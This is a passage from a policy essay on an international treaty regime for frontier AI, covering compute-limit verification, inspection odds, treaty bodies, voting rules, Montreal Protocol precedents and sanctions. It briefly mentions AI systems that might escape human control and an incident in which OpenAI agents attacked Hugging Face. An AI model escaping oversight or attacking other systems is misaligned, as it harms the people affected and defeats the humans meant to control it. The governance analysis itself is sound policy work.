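The most serious difference between verifying limits on AI and on nuclear material may be that the dangerous amount of computation doesn't stay fixed. Physics determines roughly how much plutonium a bomb needs, so the IAEA's 8-kilogram threshold will still make sense in 50 years, but the computation needed for a given AI capability falls every year. Nuclear material also gives off radiation that instruments can recognise, and inspectors can find traces of it long after a state has moved it, while chips leave nothing comparable.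 Unlike plutonium, a trained model can be copied, so a state that has trained one in secret can store copies anywhere, and detecting the training run after it has ended may be too late.

States' motives also differ between nuclear arms control and AI. Daley notes that some nuclear agreements rested on both sides accepting that neither could win a nuclear war. If one side expects a lead in AI to bring lasting dominance, it gains little from letting a rival see how far ahead it is.

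Hatz replies that comparing AI with nuclear technology can be useful even when the two differ, because the comparison can show which nuclear policies would fail for AI. That seems right for inspection methods. The nuclear treaties show how rivals can station inspectors at each other's factories, but they are poor evidence that the United States and China would agree to such inspections for AI.

### Proving compliance without giving away secrets

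To check whether a training run stayed below a limit, a monitor may ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected and what they are running. Daley points out that the answers also show how quickly a state can mobilise its computing power and which sites do military work. He thinks inspections should be designed to separate evidence of compliance from all other information, and to let the inspected state check what information left the site.

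New START used a simple version of this. Inspectors could count the warheads on a missile, but the host covered them to hide their design. For AI, Baker and colleagues propose computers that both sides guard. The inspectors would supply and run the machines, and the inspected state would control everything that left the room. The state could load its model and training records, and the machines would run the agreed checks and output only a short result, such as "pass" or "fail".

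Even short answers reveal information if there are enough of them. A year of reports could show how often a laboratory trains new models or how reliable its chips are, especially if a rival's AI systems combined the reports with satellite images and job advertisements. The inspected state also has to consider what better AI might learn from the same data in ten years, so old data should be deleted on a fixed schedule.

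Daley worries most that these problems make each other worse. A state that fears spying will restrict access, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Opponents of the treaty in the other country can use that doubt to demand more intrusive inspections, which increases the fear of spying. Better monitoring technology does not necessarily help, since it can also make spying easier. Daley recommends joint tests before negotiators take fixed positions, to measure what each method detects and what other information it reveals. Scientists did this for the nuclear test ban, but it took two decades.

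### How much certainty is enough

In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. Daley describes both numbers as political judgements about how much doubt to accept rather than technical findings. The talks on a complete ban failed, and the treaty signed that year left underground tests legal.

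The same two numbers would make a real difference for AI. If inspectors visit a site on $k$ randomly chosen days a year, the chance that at least one visit falls during a secret 90-day run there is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{90}{365}\right)^{k}.$$

Three visits would catch the run 57 per cent of the time, and seven would catch it 86 per cent of the time. These figures assume that inspectors would recognise the run when they saw it. If they had only an even chance of recognising it on each visit, seven visits would catch it about 60 per cent of the time.

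Inspections could not make compliance certain, however many there were. During the debate on the INF Treaty, the American negotiator Paul Nitze proposed that verification was good enough if it could detect a militarily significant violation in time for the other side to respond and deny the violator any benefit. A few hidden missiles would not have changed the balance between two countries with thousands of warheads, but a single hidden AI model might if it were far more capable than anyone else's. An AI treaty would therefore need a higher chance of detection and an earlier warning.

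The necessary probability of detection depends on what the treaty asks states to do. If it only requires them to declare large training runs, an undetected violation gives the other states less warning, and a 60 per cent chance of detection may be enough. If a state has stopped its own developers because it trusts others to do the same, one undetected violation could leave it permanently behind. That state could reasonably ask for a probability of 90 per cent or more, with detection in the first weeks of a run. Existing methods could not provide that for a ban with a threshold of $10^{24}$ FLOP.

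Parties would also have to deal with false alarms. If inspectors checked 1,000 sites every month and wrongly suspected a violation in 1 per cent of the checks, they would raise 120 false alarms a year. Baker and colleagues recommend first requesting clarification, then conducting a focused investigation, and only then temporarily pausing the suspected cluster. The protocol should give each step a deadline measured in days, because a 90-day run could otherwise finish while officials were still seeking clarification.

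## Building the institutions and their decision rules

Inspectors who find a suspicious cluster of chips need to report it to a body with the authority to pause it. Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose five bodies to run the CIGI protocol. A council of governments would make the political decisions, and a commission of scientists would assess risks. An agency would write standards and monitor compliance, a joint laboratory would build systems too risky for companies to build, and an adjudicator would settle disputes. States could create these bodies or adapt existing ones.

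### One model's path through the five bodies

Suppose an American company has developed a model that keeps learning while people use it. Most current models stay fixed until the developer updates them, so the results of tests done before release still apply a month later. Test results for the new model could be out of date within days.

The AI commission would first estimate the risk of each type of system from capability tests and from proxies such as training computation, and would revise the estimate as safety methods improve. The nearest precedent is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has reviewed climate science for governments since 1988. Governments help choose the IPCC's questions and approve its summaries, while scientists assess the evidence. The IPCC does no research of its own. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape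 Global Governance*, IPCC reports come in cycles of six to seven years, and approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. The AI commission would have to test an unpublished model and give an answer within weeks, so governments could not approve its findings line by line.

The council would decide how much risk each tier may contain. It would also amend the protocol, set the laboratory's priorities and decide on enforcement. The outline doesn't specify which body assigns models to tiers. If the council assigned them, governments could trade favours, each voting for a lenient tier for the other's company. It would be better if the council fixed the limits in advance and the commission's risk estimate determined each model's tier.

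The council could model its membership on the IAEA's Board of Governors. *Governing dual-use technologies* explains that 13 of the board's 35 seats go to states with advanced nuclear technology, while the IAEA's member states elect the other 22 for two-year terms, balanced by region. But the IAEA can't punish violations itself, and its board can only refer them to the UN Security Council, where the United States or China could veto any action. The AI council would therefore need its own power to order a temporary stop.

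If the new model's risk is manageable, the company needs a licence. The agency would write the common standards and accredit national bodies to issue licences and carry out audits. In countries without such a body, it would do that work itself. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) similarly sets standards and leaves states to certify their own aircraft and airlines. Its council adopts a standard by a two-thirds vote, and the standard takes effect unless a majority of states disapproves. A state that can't comply need only notify ICAO of the difference, which would be too generous an exemption for dangerous AI.

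Aviation also shows the danger of relying on national certification. The American regulator let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. China grounded the plane two days before the United States did. ICAO had no power to ground it anywhere. The AI agency should be able to suspend a national licence when it finds the licensing body has missed a serious problem.

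Suppose the standards require weekly tests of any model that keeps learning, and the American national body refuses to license a company's model because the company won't allow the tests. The company could sue in an American court. If the American government thought the standard itself was unreasonable, it could take the dispute to the adjudicator, which would recommend a remedy to the council. The refusal should stand in the meantime, because otherwise the company could deploy the model and retire it before the dispute was settled.

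The International Court of Justice is one precedent for the adjudicator, but it can hear a case only if both states have consented to its jurisdiction, and a judgment usually takes years. It can issue interim orders faster. In March 2022, less than three weeks after Ukraine applied, it ordered Russia to suspend its military operations in Ukraine, but Russia ignored the order.

The World Trade Organization (WTO) had a stronger system. A ruling took effect unless every member rejected it, and a state that won could impose tariffs if the loser did not comply. Then the United States blocked new appointments to the WTO's appeals body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019. The body now has no judges, but a losing state can still appeal to it. The AI protocol could prevent this by keeping each judge in office until a successor arrives.

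### What existing bodies already do

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI does part of the commission's job. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity and are asked to produce one summary report a year. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel can describe a growing danger but is not supposed to tell governments what limit to adopt. Its preliminary report covered seven areas, from AI science to child safety, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

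The panel can also publish shorter briefs between reports. Its first, on the OpenAI agents, came out in September 2026, about two months after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. That is far quicker than the IPCC publishes, but the Council on Foreign Relations notes that the briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports.

The panel could not become the protocol's commission without a new mandate. It synthesises existing research and has no right to test companies' models. The resolution also limits it to non-military AI, but a safety protocol has to cover any military system that might escape human control. The panel's future is also uncertain because the General Assembly may reconsider its terms of reference in the session that begins in September 2027.

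The panel also lacks American support. The General Assembly created it without a vote in August 2025. When the Assembly appointed the members in 2026, 117 states voted in favour and the United States and Paraguay voted against, according to the United Nations. Inquirer Plus quotes an American delegate who said that the United States would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence. Since the United States objects this strongly to a panel that only writes reports, persuading it to accept an agency with powers over its companies will be much harder.

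National AI safety institutes do the testing that the panel can't, but they generally have no power to license or stop a model. Chatham House, a London think tank, writes that regulators mostly rely on developers' own reports or on access that developers grant voluntarily. Britain gave its institute £100 million for its first two years, which Chatham House says is less than the major AI companies spend in a week. The institutes could become the national bodies that the agency accredits, once their governments give them legal powers and more money. No existing body could decide which international tier a model belongs in.

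### Five ways to vote

The CIGI outline has no voting rule for the council. The table shows how five common rules would affect a proposal to move the American company's model to a stricter tier.

| Rule | Who uses it | Could the proposal pass? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | Wassenaar Arrangement on arms and dual-use exports | Only if no state objected | One state can block any change |
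| Qualified majority | Executive council for the Chemical Weapons Convention | Yes, even if the United States objected | A powerful state may ignore the result or leave |
| Weighted votes | International Monetary Fund | Not without the United States, if votes followed computing power | The main developer regulates itself |
| Great-power veto | UN Security Council | Only if no great power objected | It protects the states that most need supervision |
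| Double majority | Montreal Protocol | It depends on how states are grouped | A very small group gives each member a veto |

Consensus is a poor rule for limits that need frequent updates. *Governing dual-use technologies* reports that Russia has faced accusations of single-handedly blocking updates to the Wassenaar Arrangement's export control lists. Chatham House says that consensus at the UN can weaken a text until every state accepts it.

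If votes were proportional to each state's share of the leading computing power, the United States would have 75% of them and China 15%. The United States could then reach a two-thirds majority alone, so other states would have little reason to join.

A double majority would be fairer, but its effect depends on how states are grouped. Suppose a decision needs a majority of the states with frontier developers and a majority of all the others. If only the United States and China are in the first group, each has a veto, because a majority of two is two. If the first group is instead the 15 states with the most computing power, eight of them could outvote both countries. The larger group would make the council more effective, but the United States and China would be less likely to ratify.

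The decision rule could also depend on whether a model is moving to a stricter or looser tier. Borrowing from the WTO, the protocol could let a move to a stricter tier take effect immediately and last 90 days unless two-thirds of the council overturned it. The United States would then be unable to block a restriction alone and would need allies to overturn it. Because this would give the commission's scientists considerable power, they should need new evidence to restrict the same model for another 90 days. Moving a model to a looser tier would require a double majority.

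### The Montreal Protocol's adjustment procedure

Ozone negotiators found a way to tighten limits without asking every parliament to ratify them again. Article 2(9) of the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) calls such a change an adjustment. It works as follows:

1. Expert panels assess the science, the environmental effects, and the available technology and its costs. The parties review the controls on this basis at least every four years.
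2. The secretariat sends any proposed adjustment to all the parties at least six months before the meeting that will decide on it.
3. The parties try to reach consensus. If they can't, a two-thirds majority of those voting is enough, as long as it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others.
4. The official who keeps the treaty notifies the parties of the decision. It normally takes effect six months later and binds all of them, including any that voted against it.

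An earlier text from the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) shows that the two-thirds majority originally had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled substances. This favoured the industrialised countries, which used most of the chemicals. The parties replaced this rule with the double majority in a 1990 amendment, when they were trying to get more developing countries to join. In practice, they have adopted every adjustment by consensus, so the vote has mattered mainly as an incentive to compromise.

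An adjustment can change how much of a listed substance parties may produce or consume, and by when. Adding a new substance requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. The Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) and the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* give the dates for two adjustments. The amendment in the table, described in the UK government's *Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (2024), added hydrofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerants that warm the climate.

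| Change | Adopted | In force | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| London adjustments | 29 June 1990 | 7 March 1991 | 8 months |
| Vienna adjustments | 7 December 1995 | 5 August 1996 | 8 months |
| Kigali Amendment | 15 October 2016 | 1 January 2019 | 26 months |

Eight months is fast for a treaty, but the six months' notice brings the total to at least 14. A proposal that misses the deadline for one annual meeting has to wait for the next. Leading AI companies release new models every few months, so several generations could appear before a new limit took effect.

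If the computation needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, in 14 months it falls by a factor of

$$6^{14/12} \approx 8.$$

A state might propose a limit of $10^{25}$ FLOP because a dangerous capability currently requires that much compute. By the time the limit took effect, about $1.2 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP would be enough. Even if the required compute fell only threefold a year, the limit would be nearly four times too high.

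An AI protocol could keep the binding vote but shorten the rest of the process. If the council sat permanently, it could give two weeks' notice of a vote and apply the result 30 days later. Even if the necessary computation fell sixfold a year, it would fall by only about a fifth in those six weeks. The commission would have to update its assessments continuously, since reviewing them every four years would be useless.

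Governments may not accept such fast changes. The ozone timetable gave companies time to switch to other chemicals, whereas an AI company might have to abandon a training run that was legal when it began. Legislatures might also object to being bound by limits they never saw. In 2006 a US appeals court held that courts could not enforce a decision by the Montreal parties on exemptions for a pesticide, partly because it doubted that Congress could delegate lawmaking to an international body. The pesticide decision was not an adjustment, but a company could make the same argument against a new compute limit.

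The treaty could reduce this problem by setting bounds in the text that states ratify. For example, it might let the council lower a compute limit by up to tenfold a year and require an amendment for anything more. Each state's implementing law would then automatically apply any limit within those bounds. The annex should also cover post-training, inference and the size of chip clusters from the start, even if some of the limits start very high. If it covered only training, a limit on inference would need an amendment, as limits on hydrofluorocarbons did under the Montreal Protocol.

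### The case for a joint laboratory

Cass-Beggs and colleagues would allow only the joint laboratory to train systems above the limit for licensed development, because a laboratory without a competitor could run a six-month safety test without falling behind. Two companies a month apart in development would each have a reason to skip the test, since whichever one ran it would fall behind the other.

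A model of technology races by Stafford and colleagues, which Hatz reviews, supports part of this argument. In the model, closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous, and spending on safety can increase the total risk because developers then release less mature systems sooner. Licensed companies could react to better safety methods in this way, while a laboratory with no rivals would have little reason to hurry.

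But the laboratory could still face competition from outside. If a secret project is six months behind, the laboratory can spend at most about six months on extra safety work before the project catches up. The laboratory would end the race only if verification worked and the main AI powers joined. Even then, companies would continue to compete just below the limit.

The usual precedent is CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Since 1954 European countries have pooled their money there to build machines that none of them could easily afford alone. Its 25 member states pay in proportion to their national income, and each has one vote. But CERN publishes its results and has no monopoly on particle physics research, and neither the United States nor China is a member. It shows that states can share the cost of research, but not that they would give up their own research programs.

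ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in southern France, is a better political precedent because the United States, China, Russia and the European Union are all partners. They signed the agreement in 2006 and planned to start the reactor in 2016, but now expect research to begin in 2034. An AI laboratory could start much sooner by using existing data centres. Each ITER partner makes some of the parts, which spreads the technology to all of them. An AI laboratory could not copy this practice, because spreading dangerous AI technology would defeat much of its purpose.

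### Power, theft and single points of failure

Whoever controlled the laboratory might control the most capable AI system in the world. Under the CIGI protocol, the council would have to authorise each project above the limit, on the agency's recommendation. The laboratory could also encrypt a model's weights and split the key among seven states, so that any five could run the model and any three could block it. However, the weights have to be decrypted while the model is running, and the country hosting the data centre could seize the machines then. Dividing the work among several countries would make seizure harder but would give thieves more sites to attack.

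Theft is a serious problem because the laboratory would employ people whose governments want its secrets. Toby Ord notes that Soviet spies undermined the Manhattan Project's security. He expects key ideas about AI to leak even with the same level of security, which would leave rivals close behind. In the 1970s the engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a uranium enrichment company that Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had set up together. He took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan, which used them in its nuclear weapons programme. To reduce this risk, an AI laboratory could limit each employee to one part of a project, but researchers who can't see the whole system may miss its dangers.

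A single laboratory could also make a catastrophic mistake. If its researchers misunderstood how to control a system, nobody outside would have an equally capable one on which to discover the error. A second team, with its own management and full access to the model, could try to show that the model was unsafe. The second team should not build frontier systems itself, because the two might then race each other.

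The leading states may refuse to share, and this objection is the hardest to answer. Chatham House argues that the United States has no incentive to constrain its AI industry through international agreements, and that China can't accept rules giving outsiders access to confidential weights and training processes. A joint laboratory would require far more access than an inspection. The two governments might change their minds if they came to fear their own systems more than each other's, but this has not happened yet.

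### The Baruch Plan

The United States once offered to give up a technology of this importance. In 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs, its representative Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority control uranium and other raw materials and have a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities. The authority would inspect every country, and no state could use its veto to escape punishment. The United States would dispose of its bombs once the system of control was working.

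The Soviet Union instead wanted states to ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones before agreeing on controls, and it wanted to keep the veto. In December 1946 the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further without Soviet agreement, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

Zaidi and Dafoe, whom Hatz reviews, attribute the plan's failure to growing Cold War tensions, concerns about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics. Boudreaux emphasises the Soviet belief that the plan would make American dominance permanent. That explanation is convincing because the Soviet Union would have had to stop its programme and admit inspectors while the United States still had its bombs. Even after giving them up, the United States would have kept the experience of building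 them, which the Soviet Union lacked.

The joint AI laboratory could fail for the same reason. If the United States and China stopped separate frontier development today, American companies would keep most of the chips and experience. China might see the laboratory as a way to preserve that lead. The two countries would therefore have to make concessions in matched steps. For example, each could move the same number of chips into the laboratory on the same day, and neither would close its own frontier projects until the laboratory could do equivalent work.

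Agreement is easier now than in 1946 in one respect, because China already has leading AI companies, while the Soviet Union then had no bomb. Boudreaux notes that the Non-Proliferation Treaty succeeded only after the superpowers had become vulnerable to each other, and he doubts that AI rivals will reach a similar understanding soon. Agreement is also harder because private companies own the frontier models. The American government owned its bombs, but it would have to buy or seize the AI technology it wanted to share.

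States could start with a laboratory that does only safety research, a function the CIGI outline already includes. It could study models that companies no longer use and develop better tests for the commission. Staff from rival countries would learn to work together under tight security before anyone had to hand over a frontier project, though this would not end the race. States would also find out whether the laboratory could keep even an old model secure before they gave it a monopoly.

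### Paying for the bodies without letting them be captured

The agency and the commission would cost little relative to the size of the industry. A yearly fee of $100 on each of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI has counted would raise about $2 billion, several times the IAEA's regular budget. Governments should collect the fee under national law and pass it on, so that a company couldn't threaten to withhold it after an unwelcome finding. Most of the money would come from the United States, which could make the same threat. To help guard against that, the institutions could keep a reserve large enough for a year's work and suspend the vote of any state two years behind on its payments.

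The laboratory would cost far more if it built frontier systems. Chatham House cites a projection by OpenAI's chief executive that a single future training run could cost $100 billion, as much as the chip fee would raise in 50 years. Member states would have to pay most of that or contribute chips, and they would probably demand influence in return. A rule like CERN's, under which each state pays according to its income and has one vote, would limit that influence, but it may not attract the largest contributors.

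The UN panel's funding is a poor model. The General Assembly encourages voluntary contributions from states, foundations and the private sector. It requires the contributions to be published, so the public would know if an AI company was paying for the panel's work, but the panel might still hesitate to offend a donor.

Its rules on membership are better. Candidates must disclose their financial, professional and personal interests, and no more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation. Even so, the Council on Foreign Relations found that four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies. This may be acceptable for a body that writes general reports, because it brings in expertise. But the commission's findings would determine whether a company could sell its product, so its members should not work for or own shares in any AI company, and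 should wait two years after leaving the commission before joining one. Company researchers could still give evidence.

The five bodies could also influence one another. If the commission moved more models to the tolerable tier, the laboratory would get more projects and a larger budget. Under the CIGI outline, the council would consider the laboratory's recommendations, which could include where to draw the line between tiers. The United States had a similar problem with its Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until Congress split it up in 1974. The laboratory should therefore have no say in the tiers, and outside testers should assess its systems at least as strictly as any company's.

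## Getting states to join and responding to violations

The council and its inspectors would have no authority over a state that had not joined the protocol. States can be tempted to stay out and free-ride, as economists call it. If other states restrain their developers, a state outside the protocol benefits from the extra safety while its own companies keep working without those restraints and gain an advantage over their competitors.

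### Two states that can restrain or race

Suppose states A and B each decide whether to restrain their frontier developers or let them race. In each cell of the table, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's. The numbers are invented.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 30, 30 | 0, 40 |
| A races | 40, 0 | 10, 10 |

If B holds back, A gets 30 by holding back and 40 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 10 by racing. Whatever B does, A does better by racing, and the same is true for B. They therefore both race and get 10 each, although each would have got 30 if both had held back.

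This table leaves out the danger of racing. Suppose that if one or both states race, there is a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe that lowers each state's payoff by 200. Each state's expected payoff then falls by 20 in every case except mutual restraint.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 30, 30 | −20, 20 |
| A races | 20, −20 | −10, −10 |

A now does better to restrain if B restrains, but it still does better to race if B races. Each state would keep a promise to restrain if it were sure the other would too, so good verification might be enough to sustain the agreement. But a government that believed the chance of catastrophe was below 5 per cent would still prefer to race, even if the other restrained.

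In a 2012 experiment by the economist Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg, volunteers could each give up some money to help their group avoid a large shared loss. Groups usually avoided the loss when they knew how much they had to contribute in total, but cooperation collapsed when they knew only a range. States face similar uncertainty because nobody knows how capable an AI system must be before people lose control of it, so fear of disaster alone may not keep them cooperating.

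The threat of losing trade can lead even a government that doubts the danger to restrain its developers. In the first table, suppose trade between A and B is worth 15 to each, and a state that restrains its developers trades only with others that do the same. If A races alone, it now gets 25 instead of 40, which is less than the 30 it would get by restraining. But B also loses 15 by cutting off trade, so A may not believe that B would do it.

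A state might also join and then cheat in secret, which gains it 10 in the first table. As with fines on companies, the penalty $F$ has to outweigh the gain on average. If inspectors catch half of all violations, this means

$$0.5 \times F > 10, \quad \text{or} \quad F > 20.$$

If a state stood to gain 10 units by cheating and inspectors caught 90 per cent of violations, a penalty of just over 11 would be enough to deter it. If they caught 10 per cent, the penalty would have to exceed 100. These figures assume that the state keeps its gain even when caught, for example by hiding a copy of the model, and that punishment always follows. If inspectors caught half of violations and other governments let off half the states caught, the penalty would have to exceed 40.

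Barrett's work suggests that a treaty with harsh penalties for members and no consequences for non-members will attract few states, because a state can avoid the penalties by not joining. In his 1994 model of treaties that no outside authority enforces, many countries join only when cooperation achieves little more than they would achieve separately. To attract more members when the stakes are high, a treaty has to put non-members at a disadvantage or reward states for joining.

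### How the Montreal Protocol made joining worthwhile

The Montreal Protocol used trade restrictions to encourage states to join. Its parties had to stop importing CFCs from non-parties within a year of its entry into force. Later bans covered CFC exports to non-parties and imports from them of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. A country that stayed out could keep making CFCs, but it would lose most of its foreign customers. South Korea, which exported many such products, joined in 1992, and the trade rules seem to have been one reason.

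A trade ban like this needs a critical mass of members. Suppose a state has 50 equally important trading partners, each worth 1 to it, and saves 10 by ignoring the treaty's rules. If $k$ of the partners are members, the state can trade with those $k$ if it joins and with the other $50 - k$ if it doesn't. Joining pays when

$$k > (50 - k) + 10, \quad \text{or} \quad k > 30.$$

The ban would keep this state out if there were 20 members but bring it in if there were 40. The Montreal ban covered far fewer goods, but the same logic applied. The Montreal Protocol could not take effect until at least 11 parties, together using at least two-thirds of the world's CFCs, had ratified it, so members already made up most of the market when the bans began.

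The main reward for developing countries that joined was the Multilateral Fund, which the parties created in 1990. It pays the extra cost of switching to other chemicals, such as new equipment for a refrigerator factory. The first three-year budget was $160 million, with up to $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Developing and industrialised countries have equal numbers of seats on the fund's committee, which makes it harder for donors to impose their own terms.

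Every member of the United Nations had joined the protocol by 2009, and *Lessons for COP30*, an article on the environmental news site Earth.Org, credits it with phasing out 98 per cent of ozone-depleting substances. Barrett attributes much of this participation to the trade measures, though their effect is hard to separate from that of cheap substitutes. States rarely had to use the trade ban, but that would also be true if the threat of it worked.

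### The nuclear bargain

The Non-Proliferation Treaty's main reward for forgoing nuclear weapons is help with peaceful nuclear technology. The treaty has 191 parties, but India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three built nuclear weapons.

India also showed that a state can misuse the reward. In 1974 it tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and in 1992 they agreed to sell nuclear technology only to countries that let inspectors into all their nuclear facilities (except the five recognised nuclear powers). In 2008 they exempted India from this rule, because the United States wanted it as a partner. States that had given up nuclear weapons to get this technology could reasonably ask what they had gained, since India could now buy it and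 keep its weapons.

### Chips, models and shared benefits

Under the MIRI agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues, a state would join partly to get chips. Inspectors would track sales of AI chips, normally approving those between members and refusing those to non-members. They would be more cautious about sales of chipmaking machines, because an AI chip is useful for only a few years, while a factory could keep supplying a state long after that state left the agreement. Non-members could still rent chips in a member's data centre under supervision. If that proved too generous, members could cut off both the rentals and online access to AI models.

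A ban on chip trade with non-parties needs an exception like the one in the Montreal Protocol, which let parties trade with a non-party that obeyed the same limits and supplied data to show it. Taiwan can't join most treaties because most states do not recognise it, but it followed the ozone rules from outside. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI processors. Without a similar exception, the AI protocol might prevent its members from supplying the company that makes most of their chips.

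A chip is also a poor reward for a country without enough electricity or engineers to use it. Such a country might gain more from cheap online access to good models and money to train a regulator. Members could cut off online access the same day if the country broke the rules, but could not easily recover chips or published weights. A fifth of the yearly chip fee, about $400 million, could pay for this. That is several times the ozone fund's first annual budgets, even after adjusting for inflation.

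Scholefield and colleagues describe a plan by Robert Trager and others in which an international organisation would certify states whose regulators met common standards. Certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. This could put strong pressure on a country that wanted to sell AI services abroad, but it would be of little use against one that developed AI mainly for its own armed forces.

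These rewards would also do much less to attract the United States and China. American companies design most of the world's AI chips, so nobody could threaten the United States with a shortage. China is more exposed, but it has begun to make its own chips. According to Scholefield and colleagues, some researchers think leading states might welcome benefit sharing as a way to win customers. But for a government worried about falling behind, the main attraction would have to be its rival accepting the same limits.

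### Which states must ratify first

The protocol's limits could take effect only after both the United States and China had ratified it, so that neither could stay out and race while the other held back. In the first payoff table, each would then be choosing between a payoff of 30 if both ratified and 10 if the treaty failed. This would solve the problem of joining, but not of cheating afterwards.

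The Non-Proliferation Treaty needed ratification by the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and 40 other states before it could enter into force, and it got them in less than two years. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by 44 named states, all of which had nuclear reactors. By 2025 nine of them had not ratified, including the United States and China, so the treaty was still not in force despite more than 170 other ratifications. Russia, also one of the nine, ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023.

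An AI protocol should require ratification by as few specific states as possible before it takes effect. Naming only the United States and China would avoid giving a veto to a country like North Korea, though either of the two could still block the protocol, as the United States nearly did with Kyoto. Drafters could limit the effect of such a block by having the duties start at different times. The duties to report incidents and license developers might apply after any 20 states ratify, while the ban on the largest training runs would apply only after both the United States and China ratify.

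### Whether treaties work at all

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) provides the broadest evidence on this question. Over ten years, the team searched 11 databases, read through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured treaties' effects, Steven Hoffman recounts in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Only about 82 of the studies reported results in enough detail to combine, he told Nautilus in *Do international treaties work?* The studies measured outcomes as different as trade and child labour, so the team converted the results to one statistical scale.

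*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, found that treaties on trade and finance consistently produced the effects states intended, but those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect overall. Some treaties may have done harm. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results and was associated with more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign such treaties for the diplomatic credit, knowing that little will happen if they break them.

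Outside trade and finance, enforcement (penalties such as financial sanctions or expulsion) was the only one of four design features linked to better results. Complaint, oversight and transparency procedures made no measurable difference. The team's published research plan, *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, had already listed enforcement as something to compare, so the researchers did not pick it out after seeing the results. But the plan defined enforcement more broadly, to include "naming and shaming".

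Reciprocity may explain why trade treaties do better. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* points out that World Trade Organization members exchange concessions, so a member that breaks its commitments risks losing the concessions it received. An AI protocol could not safely rely on retaliation in kind, because a state that responded to a forbidden training run with one of its own would add to the danger. The protocol's penalties would have to come from another field, most obviously trade.

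The study has several weaknesses as a guide to AI. States choose which treaties to join, and they may accept strong penalties only where they already intend to comply. If so, the penalties would look more effective than they are. Some treaties may also have had effects that the studies were too few or too crude to detect, which is especially likely when a treaty is meant to prevent something rare. The study also included only treaties among more than two countries, which leaves out the American and Soviet missile treaties.

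The result for oversight and transparency suggests that inspections with no consequences would achieve little, though an AI protocol would still need inspectors, since nobody can punish a violation they haven't found. Poirier and Hoffman also found signs that treaties negotiated in larger forums had weaker effects, perhaps because consensus dilutes the text. Effects were largest when measured from the date of signature, smaller from ratification, and absent from entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman infer that negotiating and signing may influence governments more than the legal duties do. Another possible explanation is that governments sign after they have begun to change.

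### From assistance to sanctions

If inspectors reported that a member state had trained a model with ten times the permitted computation, the MIRI agreement would give its government 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain. If the government had simply failed to supervise a company, the sensible response would be to send experts and help it improve its regulator. This kind of help is appropriate when a state wants to comply but can't. When Russia could not meet the 1996 deadline for ending CFC production, the parties to the Montreal Protocol restricted its CFC exports, and international donors paid to close its factories, which stopped making CFCs in 2000.

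A state that broke the rules on purpose could lose privileges, such as its vote on the council or its share of the joint laboratory's results. Inspectors found that Syria had used chemical weapons in 2017, but members of the Chemical Weapons Convention did not suspend its right to vote or hold office in the convention's organisation until April 2021. The suspension was also unlikely to matter much to a government willing to gas its own citizens.

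Trade restrictions are more costly to the violator, and governments can tighten them in stages. Members might first stop sending chips and renting out computing power, then restrict other technology, and finally freeze assets or limit general trade. A chip embargo would hinder a state's next project more than its current one, which could run on chips it already had. Members should therefore suspend chip deliveries and rentals automatically when inspectors confirm a serious violation, and let the council vote on whether to resume them.

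A state that violates the protocol also needs a reason to return to compliance. Sanctions helped bring Iran to the 2015 agreement that limited its nuclear programme. *Governing dual-use technologies* recounts that the United States left the agreement in 2018 and reimposed sanctions while inspectors were still reporting that Iran complied. Iran then gradually stopped complying. An AI protocol should specify what would end each penalty and bar individual members from restoring penalties while inspectors find no violation.

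The council could also refer the case to the UN Security Council, which can order all states to impose sanctions and can authorise force. Referral would help most against a small state that had no protector among the permanent members. Russia repeatedly vetoed action against Syria over chemical weapons. Even when the permanent members agreed to punish North Korea after its first nuclear test in 2006, the sanctions did not stop its programme. Referral would be useless against the United States or China, so most of the pressure would have to come from other members of the protocol acting together.

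### Force in the MIRI agreement

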